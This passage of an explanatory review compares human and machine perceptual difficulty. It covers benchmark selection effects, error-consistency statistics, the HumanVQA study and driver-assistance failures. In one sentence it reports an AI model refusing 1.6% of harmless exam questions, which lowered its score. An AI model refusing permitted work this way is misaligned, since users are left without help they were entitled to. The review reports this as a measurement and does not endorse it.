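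Selection might even create a negative relation where none existed. If models are very good at text puzzles, a question writer has to make a text puzzle quite intricate before a model fails it, and more people will fail it too. For images, a simple picture may be enough. People would then score lower on the text questions because those questions had to be more intricate to defeat the models. The researchers do not report how many questions they had to write in each category, so we can't tell how much of the −0.64 is due to selection.

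Researchers who test language models have known about this problem for years. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, pointed out that if a model makes any errors, someone can build a test on which it scores zero. That score doesn't measure how capable the model is, and similar models will also do badly. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering a test with a strong model can also distort the ranking of the other models. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes scoring models on questions chosen with their own outputs as a form of circular analysis.

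*Humanity's First Exam* is less vulnerable to this than many such tests, because none of the 18 models in its main results was on the panels that selected the questions, and 16 of them came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. But many are successors to the panel models and may have inherited their weak spots. A seed also qualified if a panel's five models made at least one error in 20 answers between them, so a question that models miss only 2% of the time had a 33% chance of qualifying.

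The scores of 96% to 98% are therefore reasonable evidence of how these newer models handle questions that their predecessors sometimes failed. They don't show how often a model fails at everyday tasks, which is probably less often than on these questions. The negative correlation is much weaker evidence, because it depends on which questions the researchers kept. A fairer comparison needs questions that were not chosen to defeat current models, such as the 960 that *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled at random from existing tests.

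### Two other tests of human-easy images

Two other tests from late 2026 consist of visual questions that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about things that an image or video implies but doesn't show directly, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at ByteDance, contains 2,876 questions about what is visible in an image.

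GPT-6 Astra took all three tests, with very different results:

| Test | What counts as success | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Correct on a single try | 96.8% |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | Correct on a single try | 53.6% |
| *HumanSightBench* | Correct on at least one of three tries | 65.6% |

All three groups of researchers describe their questions as easy for people, but one model's failure rate on them ranges from 3% to 46%. A failure rate on "human-easy" questions therefore means little unless readers know how the researchers chose the questions.

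People scored 93.1% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The human score is high partly by design, since the researchers kept only questions on which all the reviewers agreed. But their written selection rules do not require a model to fail, so the gap is harder to attribute to choosing questions that models miss.

The researchers classified 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, 41% to missing or misreading something the scene only implied, and 5% to faulty logic. The most common single cause, at 21%, was overlooking the decisive cue. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

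These percentages are approximate because a language model assigned the causes from the question, the reference answer and the wrong answer, without seeing the image. It must often be hard to tell from text alone whether a model misperceived something or drew the wrong inference from it.

An experiment with tools gives better evidence about what causes the failures. The researchers ran some models in software that let them inspect the image again, for instance by cropping or zooming. Total failures fell from 944 to 759, and cases of overlooking the decisive cue fell from 154 to 110. But cases where a model mistook overlap in the image for alignment in space hardly changed, from 102 to 101. In one such question, GPT-6 Astra wrongly answered that a letter falling straight down from a shop sign would land on a stop sign. Zooming in can reveal small details but doesn't add information about depth.

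*HumanSightBench* found the largest weakness in counting, where no model solved more than 27.5% of the questions even with three tries. The researchers included a question only if three people independently solved it within one minute. They then removed questions that models could already answer reliably, so the low scores again partly reflect selection. They did not report which models they used for this step or where they set the cut-off.

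At least one of the counting questions also doesn't seem easy for people. It asks how many rings in an image have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. A person would have to count nearly two rings a second to finish within the time limit. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries.

Other examples fit the description better. One image contains the made-up word "cirto" in a jagged speech bubble. The researchers show answers from four models, and all four read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. They apparently gave a likely word instead of the letters on the page. In another image, a small fox faces the viewer but looks to the left, and all four models said every time that it was looking at the viewer. Su and colleagues caution that these examples do not establish what causes such errors or how common they are.

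## Whether people and vision models miss the same images

To measure how often people and models fail on the same questions, researchers need a record of which ones each got wrong. The questions must not have been chosen to defeat a model, as those in *Humanity's First Exam* were. The best records of this kind show that people and models tend to miss the same images, but that people agree with one another considerably more than with models.

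### Agreement beyond chance

Two systems can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different images. They can also agree on most images just because both are usually right. If each is right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of the images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured "error consistency", which is agreement beyond what chance would produce. If the two accuracies are *p₁* and *p₂*, two independent systems would be both right or both wrong on this share of the images:

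*expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*

Error consistency is a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ), which compares this with the agreement the researchers observed:

*κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)*

As an invented example, suppose a person and a model each get 90 of 100 images right. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The value of κ then depends on how many images they both miss:

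| Images that both miss | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the person and the model are equally accurate, a κ of 0.44 is what we would see if the model copied the person's result on 44% of the images and responded independently on the rest.

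κ is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. If the person gets 90 images right and the model gets 98, κ can't exceed 0.31, even if the person also missed both of the model's errors. A low κ for a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence that the model fails in unhuman ways.

Early results showed little overlap between the images that people and networks missed. In the 2020 study, ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories, such as dog or chair. On 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with a brain-inspired design, were much more alike in which images they missed, with a κ of 0.71.

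*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered images. The most human-like model was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million images with text. Its average κ with people was 0.28, while the most accurate model, Noisy Student, reached only 0.17.

On five of the image sets, including sketches and silhouettes, people did better than the models, and the more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other 12, where models did better than people, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. The upper limit on κ may explain part of this, because Klein and colleagues found that many of the comparisons involved very different accuracies. When they added confidence intervals, the gap between people and machines remained, but many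 of the differences between models could have been due to chance.

κ also ignores what the wrong answer was. If a person calls a bear a dog and a model calls it a chair, that counts as agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) therefore also counts how often a model gives the most common human answer, whether right or wrong. On silhouettes, this kind of agreement and accuracy came apart, so a more accurate model was not necessarily a more human-like one.

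### How long people need to look

People can recognise nearly any ordinary object in a photograph if they have enough time, so their errors are little help in judging which photographs are harder. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, instead measured how long people needed to see each image. They showed people 4,771 images for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed each image with a scrambled pattern to interrupt visual processing, and asked which of 50 objects it contained. Seven people saw each image at each of six durations. The image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most viewers identified the object correctly.

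About half of the images came from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs people took of objects in their homes. The table sorts these images by how long people needed to recognise them and shows how often two models, which had no time limit, recognised them.

| Minimum viewing time for people | ResNet-50 | CLIP (ViT-L/14 version) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 80% | 97% |
| 50 ms | 80% | 94% |
| 100 ms | 63% | 89% |
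| 150 ms | 53% | 81% |
| 250 ms | 45% | 78% |
| 10 seconds | 27% | 70% |

CLIP and ResNet-50 both make more errors on images that people need longer to recognise. CLIP makes fewer errors overall, but they are more concentrated in these images. Its error rate is about 11 times as high on the images people recognise most slowly as on those they recognise fastest, compared with less than four times for ResNet-50.

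In a laboratory check with 12 people and 200 of the images, people got nearly all of them right when they had 10 seconds, even the ones that take longest to recognize. The viewing time people need for these images predicts a lot about the models. The errors people make with plenty of time would predict almost nothing, because almost all of the images would count as easy.

The researchers cropped each image to the object, which removed most of the clutter, so the result concerns how hard an object is to recognise rather than how hard it is to find. Mayo and colleagues describe the slow images, those that people needed to view for longer, as less typical, with more partly hidden objects and difficult lighting. But when they checked existing human labels for 16 features, such as pose and lighting, they found no correlation with viewing time. Identifying slow images therefore probably requires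 timing people as they look at them.

### Four measures of human difficulty for the same questions

In November 2026, Kang and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology published *HumanVQA*, which compares people with vision-language models question by question. They drew 96 questions at random from each of ten existing tests or parts of tests, 960 in total, and reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and one wrong one. In total, 153 people completed 35,136 trials. Of these, 100 people took part online, 20 took part in a laboratory, and 33 answered a subset of the questions with the original two to five options.

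Each question appeared under four viewing conditions. These are the results for the online participants:

| Condition | Time with the image | Question shown first? | Accuracy | κ between one person and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | No | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Yes | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | No | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Yes | 81.0% | 0.63 |

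("Unlimited" means that people decided when to move on, although the software cut in after 50 seconds on 14 trials.)

People would get 50% by guessing alone, so these scores overstate how often they knew the answer. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it 34% of the time after a glimpse and 62% in guided search. On 192 of the questions, guided-search accuracy was 73.6% with two options but 57.8% with the original options.

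Whether a model does better than people can depend on how people view the images. Thirteen of the 20 models did better than people who had only a glimpse, but only six did better than people in guided search. The viewing condition can also change which questions people find harder. All five people who saw one question in guided search got it right, but only one of six did after a glimpse. These groups are small, so some of these changes will be due to chance.

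The most extreme case is V*, a test that asks about small details in large images. Its creators reported a human accuracy of 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues measured 60.6%, not far above guessing, in guided search on 96 of its questions. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since the first covers the full test in its original format. Participants in *HumanVQA* saw images at most 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom in, so many of the details may have been too small to see. Display size can therefore make the same question easy or very hard for people.

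Most published human scores omit how long people could look at the image and how large it was, as do most claims that a question is "easy for people". Kang and colleagues checked the reports on 101 tests of this kind and found that 52 gave no human baseline. Of the other 49, only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

### Which questions people and models missed

Kang and colleagues compared models' errors with the majority result among the four to nine people who had answered each question online in a given condition. The highest agreement between a model and that majority was a κ of about 0.4. In guided search, an individual's agreement with the majority of the others was 0.63, so the best models reached roughly two-thirds of a person's level of agreement.

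A κ of 0.4 can still mean substantial overlap between the errors of people and models. The most accurate model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, was right 93.5% of the time and missed about 62 questions. Most people in guided search got 28 of those right and missed the other 34 or so. Kang and colleagues' counts imply that there were between 66 and 105 questions in total that most people missed. If the model's errors had been unrelated to people's, only four to seven of its errors would have been on those questions.

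More than half of this model's errors were on questions that most people also missed. By contrast, the six least accurate models each missed between 290 and 353 questions that most people got right. As with CLIP and ResNet-50, the more accurate model's errors were more concentrated on what people find hard.

#### Questions that people found easy

On 518 questions, at least 85% of the people in guided search chose the correct answer. All eleven of the stronger models (those with accuracies of 72% or more) solved 261 of these questions, and between three and ten of them solved each of another 255. Nine or more of the eleven failed on only two questions.

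This is good evidence that there is no large set of questions that people find easy and nearly all models reliably get wrong. It is weaker evidence that the models can answer such questions without guessing, because a model that can't see the decisive detail still has a 50% chance of choosing the right option. If all eleven models guessed independently on a question, nine or more would be wrong only about 3% of the time. There were two questions that nearly every model got wrong, which is about what we would expect if all eleven had guessed on 60 questions. Open-ended questions would expose such a shared weakness more clearly.

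The 257 easy questions that at least one model missed also matter, because someone who uses only one model gains little from other models' correct answers.

#### Questions that people found hard

Each model also correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people in guided search missed. For the eleven stronger models, 76% of these questions came from V*, MME-RealWorld and RealWorldQA, three tests that require people to find details in real-world scenes. These tests supplied only 30% of all the questions.

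Kang and colleagues suggest that some targets were too small to make out on the participants' screens. On 18 questions, all eleven stronger models answered correctly but at most half of the people did, and nine of those questions came from V*. Some models process a large image in several pieces at high resolution, which may let them use details that a person can't see in a small picture. This kind of difficulty comes from the display, and a person who could zoom in might find these questions easy.

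The majority results are also noisy because a median of only six people answered each question in each condition. A few different guesses could turn a question that most people missed into one that most solved. People in guided search agreed on only 70% of the questions that they missed and the stronger models solved, compared with 88% of the questions that both solved. Many of the human errors were therefore probably guesses rather than a shared misunderstanding.

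#### Where the overlap is strongest

Different kinds of models also resembled people under different viewing conditions. The six least accurate models turn the image and the text into separate numerical summaries and compare them. Their errors overlapped most with those of people who saw the image only briefly. The other 14 models feed both the image and the question into a language model. For most of these, the overlap was greatest with people who could look for as long as they liked.

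A model with low accuracy might resemble people who only glimpse an image because both make many errors. To check this, the researchers shuffled each model's correct answers among questions that people found similarly hard. This preserved the model's accuracy and its general tendency to fail on harder questions, but removed any finer match with people. For nine of the 14 language-based models, the actual errors were more like those of people in guided search than the shuffled errors were. The other group of models resembled people who only glimpse an image about as much as would be expected from their accuracy.

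The match for an individual model is uncertain. When the questions were resampled, only five of the 20 models kept the same best-matching condition at least 80% of the time. The broad difference between the two groups is better supported, but the models in one group also differ from those in the other in size and training data, so the way they combine image and text may not be what causes the difference.

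The overlap also depends on the task. It was clearest in tests that required a model to find visual evidence, such as a small object or the relation between two things. The researchers found no overlap in three tests that depend heavily on wording, such as whether a caption contains a "not". They think those errors have other causes, such as poor language understanding. This fits the idea that a weak cue can make an image hard for both people and machines, but a machine can also fail on a clear image because of how it processes the information.

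Models are also poor at predicting what people will get wrong. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict how a person would answer after seeing the image under each viewing condition. The instruction changed 9% to 60% of answers, depending on the model, but the accuracy of a model's predictions varied by at most 3 percentage points across conditions, while real people's accuracy varied by 14. On average, the predictions were slightly further from people's results than the models' ordinary answers were. Testers who want to know what people find hard therefore can't yet replace human participants with a model, at least not with these 12 models and these prompts.

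### Why the result differs from *Humanity's First Exam*

Across the skills in *Humanity's First Exam*, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, but this may be partly or wholly because the exam used questions chosen for models' failure on them. Kang and colleagues drew their questions at random, without first checking whether the 20 models could answer them. They also kept questions that most people missed, so their sample includes questions that are hard for both people and models, which *Humanity's First Exam* almost entirely lacks.

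The random sample is not entirely neutral, because some of the source tests were designed for a particular purpose. MMVP, for example, was designed to expose visual weaknesses in AI models. But it targeted weaknesses in earlier models, and it supplied only a tenth of the questions.

The two results could also both be true because they describe different things. The −0.64 is the correlation between people's and models' average accuracy across 19 skills, while *HumanVQA* compares results on individual questions. If people were better at counting objects than at solving logic puzzles, and models were the other way round, the correlation across those skills would be negative. But both people and models could still find it harder to count overlapping keys than three separate cups.

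## Explanations for the mismatch, tested against the cases

People and machines often find the same scenes hard, so an explanation of the mismatch must account for the exceptions. Bauchwitz and Cummings suggested two reasons for the mismatch they found: the bends offered an easier cue, and engineers put less effort into problems that look easy. Several other explanations fit the later cases at least as well.

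### Weak cues

A detector with limited sensitivity could pick up a sharp bend and an orange cone but miss the edge of the road. The bend changes the camera image quickly, and the cone stands out against grey tarmac. But a car drifting sideways at 0.2 metres a second gets only 2 centimetres closer to the edge every tenth of a second, and without a painted line, that edge may be just a change from tarmac to grass.

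This explanation combines two claims, that slow drifts are hard to detect and that unmarked edges are. The claim about slow drifts is doubtful, because a slow drift gives the detector more time. If a detector averages *n* independent looks at a cue, its sensitivity grows in proportion to √*n*, so four times as many looks would double it. (The gain is smaller if the edge is equally faint in every image, because the looks then share the same error.)

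The closest existing test comes from NHTSA. In *Applying Lane Keeping Support Test Track Performance to Real-Word Crash Data*, Wiacek, Forkenbrock and colleagues drove five 2017 cars at 72 km/h and used a steering robot to send each one toward a solid white line. They increased the sideways speed from 0.1 metres a second in steps of 0.1. A car passed if it crossed the line by no more than 0.4 metres.

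Faster drifts were generally harder for the cars. The Volvo XC90 passed on both sides at drift speeds up to 0.7 metres a second, the Cadillac CTS up to 0.6 and the Mercedes C300 up to 0.3. At 0.7, the Cadillac steered back only after going 1.68 metres past the line. One car, the Ford Fusion, had trouble with a slow drift. It did not react in any of three attempts at 0.1 metres a second on the left, although it passed at 0.2 and 0.3.

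By this standard, the drift in the Duke study may not have been gradual. If the car headed for the cone from the outermost lane, it moved sideways at about 0.8 metres a second. The small nudge may have produced a slower drift, though. None of the five NHTSA cars passed on both sides at 0.8 metres a second, but the testers had already stopped testing two of them at 0.5 metres a second.

Their data do allow a weak test, because the driver's nudge turned the steering wheel by between 0.7 and 7.9 degrees, and larger nudges should generally have produced faster drifts. The researchers found no link between the angle and whether the car responded. But with only 28 runs, each extra degree could plausibly have halved the odds of a response or raised them by 60%.

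The claim about missing or faint markings has better support, mostly from other tests. In the insurers' 2018 road test, the Model S crossed the line far more often on hills than on curves (also reported in Fortune, 2018). The cue weakened at the crests while the function stayed the same, whereas both changed at once in the Duke study. The worn lane line in the Mountain View crash also fits this explanation.

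The cars seem to have followed an unmarked edge on the Duke bends, which counts against this explanation. But Autosteer and the lane departure function may have used different detectors.

A weak cue also can't explain a mismatch by itself, because people need cues too. A mismatch arises only if people see the cue better than the machine or know something else, such as that a road usually continues beyond a crest.

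To isolate the effect of the cue, testers could drive a car toward a painted line and toward a bare edge at several sideways speeds, with the same function switched on and the car above that function's minimum speed. They could also test the departure function on a bend by holding the wheel straight while the road turns away. If the car responded at the bend and at the painted line but not at the bare edge, a weak cue would be the likely reason. To count false alarms, testers would also need runs where the car nears the edge without leaving the lane.

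### The threshold for steering back

When the evidence that a car is leaving its lane is weak, a designer may have good reason to let the car do nothing, because drivers often move close to a line on purpose, for instance to give a cyclist more room.

An invented example shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose harmless approaches to the edge outnumber real drifts by 1,000 to 1, and missing a real drift is 100 times as costly as steering when there was no need. The detector's score has a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless approaches and *d* for real drifts, so *d* measures sensitivity. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is then

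*threshold = d/2 + ln(k)/d*

where *k* is the number of harmless approaches per real drift divided by the relative cost of a miss, here 1,000/100 = 10.

| Sensitivity (*d*) | Best threshold | Real drifts missed | Harmless approaches that trigger steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.58 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.15 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.80 | 96% | 0.3% |

With the weakest cue, the best choice is to ignore nearly every real drift. Even at *d* = 2, the car steers unnecessarily about 36 times for every real drift it catches. So a high miss rate does not show that the designers were careless, because they may have decided that the available evidence was too weak to justify having the car steer.

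The Duke results could reflect two such thresholds, one for sounding an alarm and a higher one for steering. The cars sounded an alarm in 14 of 28 drifts and steered in seven of those 14. If the strength of the evidence followed a normal distribution across runs, the alarm threshold was at the average and the steering threshold was about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher. A weak cue with ordinary thresholds could produce this pattern, as could a strong cue with high thresholds.

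One observation suggests low sensitivity rather than a high threshold. Car 2 gave abrupt lane departure alarms several times during ordinary driving but failed to respond to six of the ten drifts. A high threshold should reduce both false and real alarms. But Bauchwitz and Cummings don't say whether those alarms were false, and the car swung from side to side in its lane, so some may have been real.

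The trade-off also appears in official scoring. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has used its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2025) since January 2026. The protocol gives up to five points for driver acceptance, as many as it gives for preventing the car from crossing a line or road edge. Among other things, testers measure how hard a driver has to turn the wheel to override the car. Unwanted steering also matters for safety because driver assistance helps only people who use it, as Klingegård and Larsson point out in *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*.

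Euro NCAP also gives points for adjusting the system to the driver's state. In the example above, suppose harmless approaches outnumber real drifts by only 100 to 1 while the driver is looking at a phone. At *d* = 2, the best threshold falls to 1, and the car misses 16% of real drifts instead of 56%. It also steers in 16% of harmless approaches, but only while the driver is distracted.

### Uneven engineering effort

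If engineers concentrate on problems that look hard, systems should do well on those and badly on problems that look easy. They should also improve on the neglected problems once someone starts working on them.

Testing this for Tesla would require knowing how much time and data the company devoted to each problem, and there is little public evidence about that. Tesla had worked on lane departures before the Duke tests. It released both of its lane departure functions ten months earlier, in May 2019, according to Engadget's *Tesla adds Lane Departure Avoidance that works when Autopilot is off* (2019). Tesla also worked on cones. InsideEVs' *Tesla Model 3 'Sees' Construction Cones And Easily Avoids Them* describes an update that let its software detect cones and show them on the screen. But Car 2 in the Duke study never avoided the cones, despite its newer computer.

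Companies may also put effort into what official tests measure. In 2022 the US new-car assessment did not include unmarked road edges, and the Center for Auto Safety (2022), a consumer group, asked NHTSA to add the test that Euro NCAP already used. American tests therefore gave carmakers less reason to work on unmarked edges. This is weak evidence about Tesla, because it also sold the Model 3 in Europe.

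#### What work-zone datasets show

Public datasets for road construction give better evidence, at least about academic research. Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *WZPlanner*, compare the datasets that researchers can use to train software for work zones:

| Year | Dataset | Size | Types of work-zone object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | nuScenes | 40,000 samples | 3, with few examples |
| 2020 | BDD100K | 100,000 samples | 0 |
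| 2021 | Relabelled part of nuScenes | 757 samples | 4 |
| 2025 | RZDG | 8,591 synthetic and 1,357 real frames | 2 |
| 2025 | ROADWork | 9,650 main frames | 15 |
| 2026 | WorkZone3D | 21,650 real samples | 3 |
| 2026 | WorkZonePlan | 149,478 synthetic and 5,178 real samples | 9 |

The two large datasets from 2020 contain very little construction. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) reports only 19 driving sequences with work zones in nuScenes. Most of the specialised data came out in 2025 and 2026.

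Work zones don't fit the Duke researchers' guess that effort went to whatever looks hard. They look hard and are dangerous for human drivers too, with 954 deaths in US work zones in 2021 cited by Ghosh and colleagues, so they should have been among the first scenes that researchers collected. Ghosh and colleagues think researchers lacked data because work zones are rare and vary so much. Effort seems to have gone first to scenes that were common and easy to record, and to work zones only after self-driving cars had failed there in public.

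Companies have private data, so their priorities may have been different. Waymo's closed-lane failures after April 2026 are also hard to blame on neglect, because they continued despite several attempts to fix them.

Shared failures are some evidence against the effort explanation for vision-language models. In Su and colleagues' test of human-easy images, all eight models they first tried failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions (16%) on all three tries. If each company had neglected different skills, there should have been fewer questions that every model failed. But the companies may all have neglected the same skills, and the way the researchers selected questions also raises the share that every model failed.

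The evidence for the effort explanation is thin. A proper test would involve asking engineers to rate how hard each problem looks before they start, then recording the hours and test runs they spend on it. A company could also assign extra work at random to some of the problems its engineers rated easy. If failures dropped much more on those problems than on similar ones without extra work, neglect would explain at least part of the mismatch.

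### Rare situations in the training data

A network learns from examples, so it may do badly in situations that are rare in its training data, even if a person would find them simple. If this explanation is right, adding examples of those situations should help more than adding ordinary ones.

Ghosh and colleagues found a large gain of this kind. Two detectors designed to find any object a user names scored 2.9 and 4.2 out of 100 on work-zone objects. A standard detector trained on the ROADWork images scored 30.4, which is still low. Some of the gain may come from learning how the researchers labelled things, such as what counts as a "vertical panel".

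Results from simulated driving point the same way. On Sahu and colleagues' work-zone routes, two existing driving programs, TransFuser++ and SimLingo, scored 26.1 and 59.3 out of 100. *Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 84.2 and 85.1 for the same two programs on the general routes of the Bench2Drive test. The work-zone routes may be harder in other ways, since two-thirds of them had fog or storms. Sahu and colleagues' own program, trained on work zones, reached only 64.4, so rarity is unlikely to be the whole problem.

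Language models make a similar error. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model missed a detail that the question had changed, and instead solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise.

Rarity does not explain some of the other failures well. Nearly every road has an edge, so the edge in the Duke test was not unusual. Recordings of normal driving less often show a car about to drive over one, and a program that learns to steer from such recordings may not learn how to recover. Yang and colleagues added 10.9 million altered driving paths to their training data, including sideways offsets and simulated collisions, partly to cover such cases. But the Duke cars' departure function may not have learned from recorded driving. A software update caused Waymo's cars to begin driving past stopped school buses, which were no rarer than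 before.

Rarity and effort are hard to separate because collecting rare examples takes work. One way to separate them would be to train two copies of a model with the same number of extra images and the same engineering time, using images of work zones for one copy and ordinary roads for the other. If only the first copy improved in work zones, the content of the data would be the reason.

### Separate functions with different goals

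A car can succeed in one scene and fail in another because different functions are in control. The clearest example is the insurers' 2018 test, in which the two Teslas hit a stationary target only when cruise control was off. The cars could evidently detect the target, so poor sensors can't explain the collisions.

The Duke results could have the same cause, since the functions active during the drifts were designed for narrower purposes than Autosteer. According to a Tesla manual for the Model S, the emergency function works only if the cameras detect the edge of the lane, "such as a lane line or curb", and Bauchwitz and Cummings mention no kerb on the track. Tesla also warns in an undated Model 3 manual that the car may not steer back if it is drifting into an empty lane, and the lane was empty in the Duke tests.

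The same undated Tesla manual gives the minimum speed for the lane departure warning as about 36 mph, just above the speed of the Duke drifts. If that limit still applied in March 2020, tiny variations in speed might have determined whether the alarm sounded. That would explain the cars' inconsistent responses, but not the seven runs in which they also steered.

Vision-language models can fail for a similar reason. On *Humanity's First Exam*, 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's tries ended in a refusal, although the questions were harmless. These refusals lowered its score on the sixteen-try measure from 67.4% to 63.0%, but they don't show whether the model could see what was in the image.

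The use of different functions can't explain the Mountain View crash, because Autosteer alone kept the car in its lane and then steered it into the gore area. To test this explanation in other cases, researchers would have to repeat the same scene with each function switched on in turn.

### Correct detection followed by a wrong decision

Waymo's flood and school bus recalls are the best examples of this failure because better detection would not have prevented either error. The seven Duke runs with an alarm but no steering are less clear examples, since an alarm may need less evidence than steering.

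Software can also make this mistake by combining correct detections badly. Sahu and colleagues describe a method that finds the boundary of a work zone by drawing a shape around groups of cones and barriers. The method can group objects from opposite sides of the road and then treat the open lane between them as blocked. Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake when they drove between cones into closed lanes.

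Yang and colleagues' driving program suggests that decision errors are fairly common. It plans a path, evaluates the plan using the same camera images, and revises it. The program completed 73.3% of the Bench2Drive routes successfully, compared with 67.3% for the best earlier programs in their comparison. Some plans therefore seem to have been wrong even though the images contained enough information to improve them. But the program also had extra training on 12.9 million driving paths, and its second look may have detected something the first had missed.

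Most wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* were perception errors, and slips in carrying out a simple text procedure were uncommon. The judging model found 132 such slips. In 42 of them, the tested model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

Researchers can test this directly in a simulator by replacing the detector's output with the true position of every object and running the same scene again. Any failures that remain must come from a step after detection.

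### Not knowing what a scene means

Waymo's cars may have detected the cones around closed lanes, and the patrol cars on Interstate 280, without interpreting them correctly. Ghosh and colleagues give another example, in which a worker turns a sign from "STOP" to "SLOW" as a truck passes. A program has to detect the change and interpret it as permission to go.

If missing knowledge is the problem, sharper images should help very little, but an explanation in words should help a lot. Researchers could test this by giving a driving model the same images with and without a sentence such as "these cones close the right lane".

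The results from the simulated work zones are mixed. SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model and may have picked up general knowledge from it, scored 33 points higher than TransFuser++, although the two were almost equal on ordinary routes. But Sahu and colleagues' program did slightly better than SimLingo, even though it is 40 times smaller and has no language model. Training on work zones can apparently make up for a lack of general knowledge, at least in simulation.

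Some failures have nothing to do with knowledge about the world. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) contains 85 visual puzzles that require looking at an image repeatedly, for instance to count its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Knowledge about the world is little help in counting regions, so weak perception is a better explanation, particularly difficulty combining small pieces of evidence from different parts of an image. Newer models may do better.

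### Moravec's argument

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec proposed a more general explanation in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but lacked a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over perhaps a billion years, while abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old. In perception and movement, people are therefore "so good that we make the difficult look easy".

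*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) restates and accepts the argument. On this view, chess is hard for people because survival never depended on it, although playing it well doesn't take much computation. The argument explains why people's judgments of how hard a task is for them can mislead engineers, since people are unaware of most of the work their brains do when they look at a road.

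*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) tries to measure the paradox with four indicators: how much people differ in skill at a task, how much training data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how efficient algorithms are compared with people. But such an index can't isolate the effect of evolution, because other factors, such as a shortage of training data, would make a task hard for a machine whatever the task's evolutionary history.

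The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejected the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology in January 2026. Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. They mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes human and machine difficulty seem like opposites.

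*Humanity's First Exam* has much the same selection problem, so the negative correlation it reports between human and model accuracy only weakly supports the paradox.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning brought rapid progress from about 2012. The essay's claim that AI reasoning remains weak in open-ended fields such as scientific research has held up less well, since by November Kelly and colleagues could cite formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. However, this progress is consistent with Narayanan's suggestion that AI improves fastest where it gets immediate and accurate feedback, because a computer can check a proof.

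Moravec's argument is too broad to explain the mismatch in driving. Following a bend and noticing a drift both depend on perception and movement, and people do both with little effort. The argument implies that both should be hard to engineer, but it doesn't explain why the Duke cars managed one and failed at the other.

### Which explanations fit which cases

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits five of the cases. It leaves out Moravec's argument because it doesn't predict which scenes a machine will fail.

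| Explanation | Duke drifts | Mountain View | Waymo flood | Waymo closed lanes | Human-easy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cue | Possible | Likely | No | Possible | Likely |
| Uneven effort | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unlikely after April | Unknown |
| Rare in training data | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Different functions | Likely | No | No | No | Rarely |
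| Wrong decision after detection | Possible | Possible | Yes | Possible | Rarely |
| Missing knowledge | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Sometimes |

More than one explanation can apply to the same failure. In Mountain View, the worn line probably made Autosteer lose the lane, and a better model of how roads work might have stopped it from following the gore.

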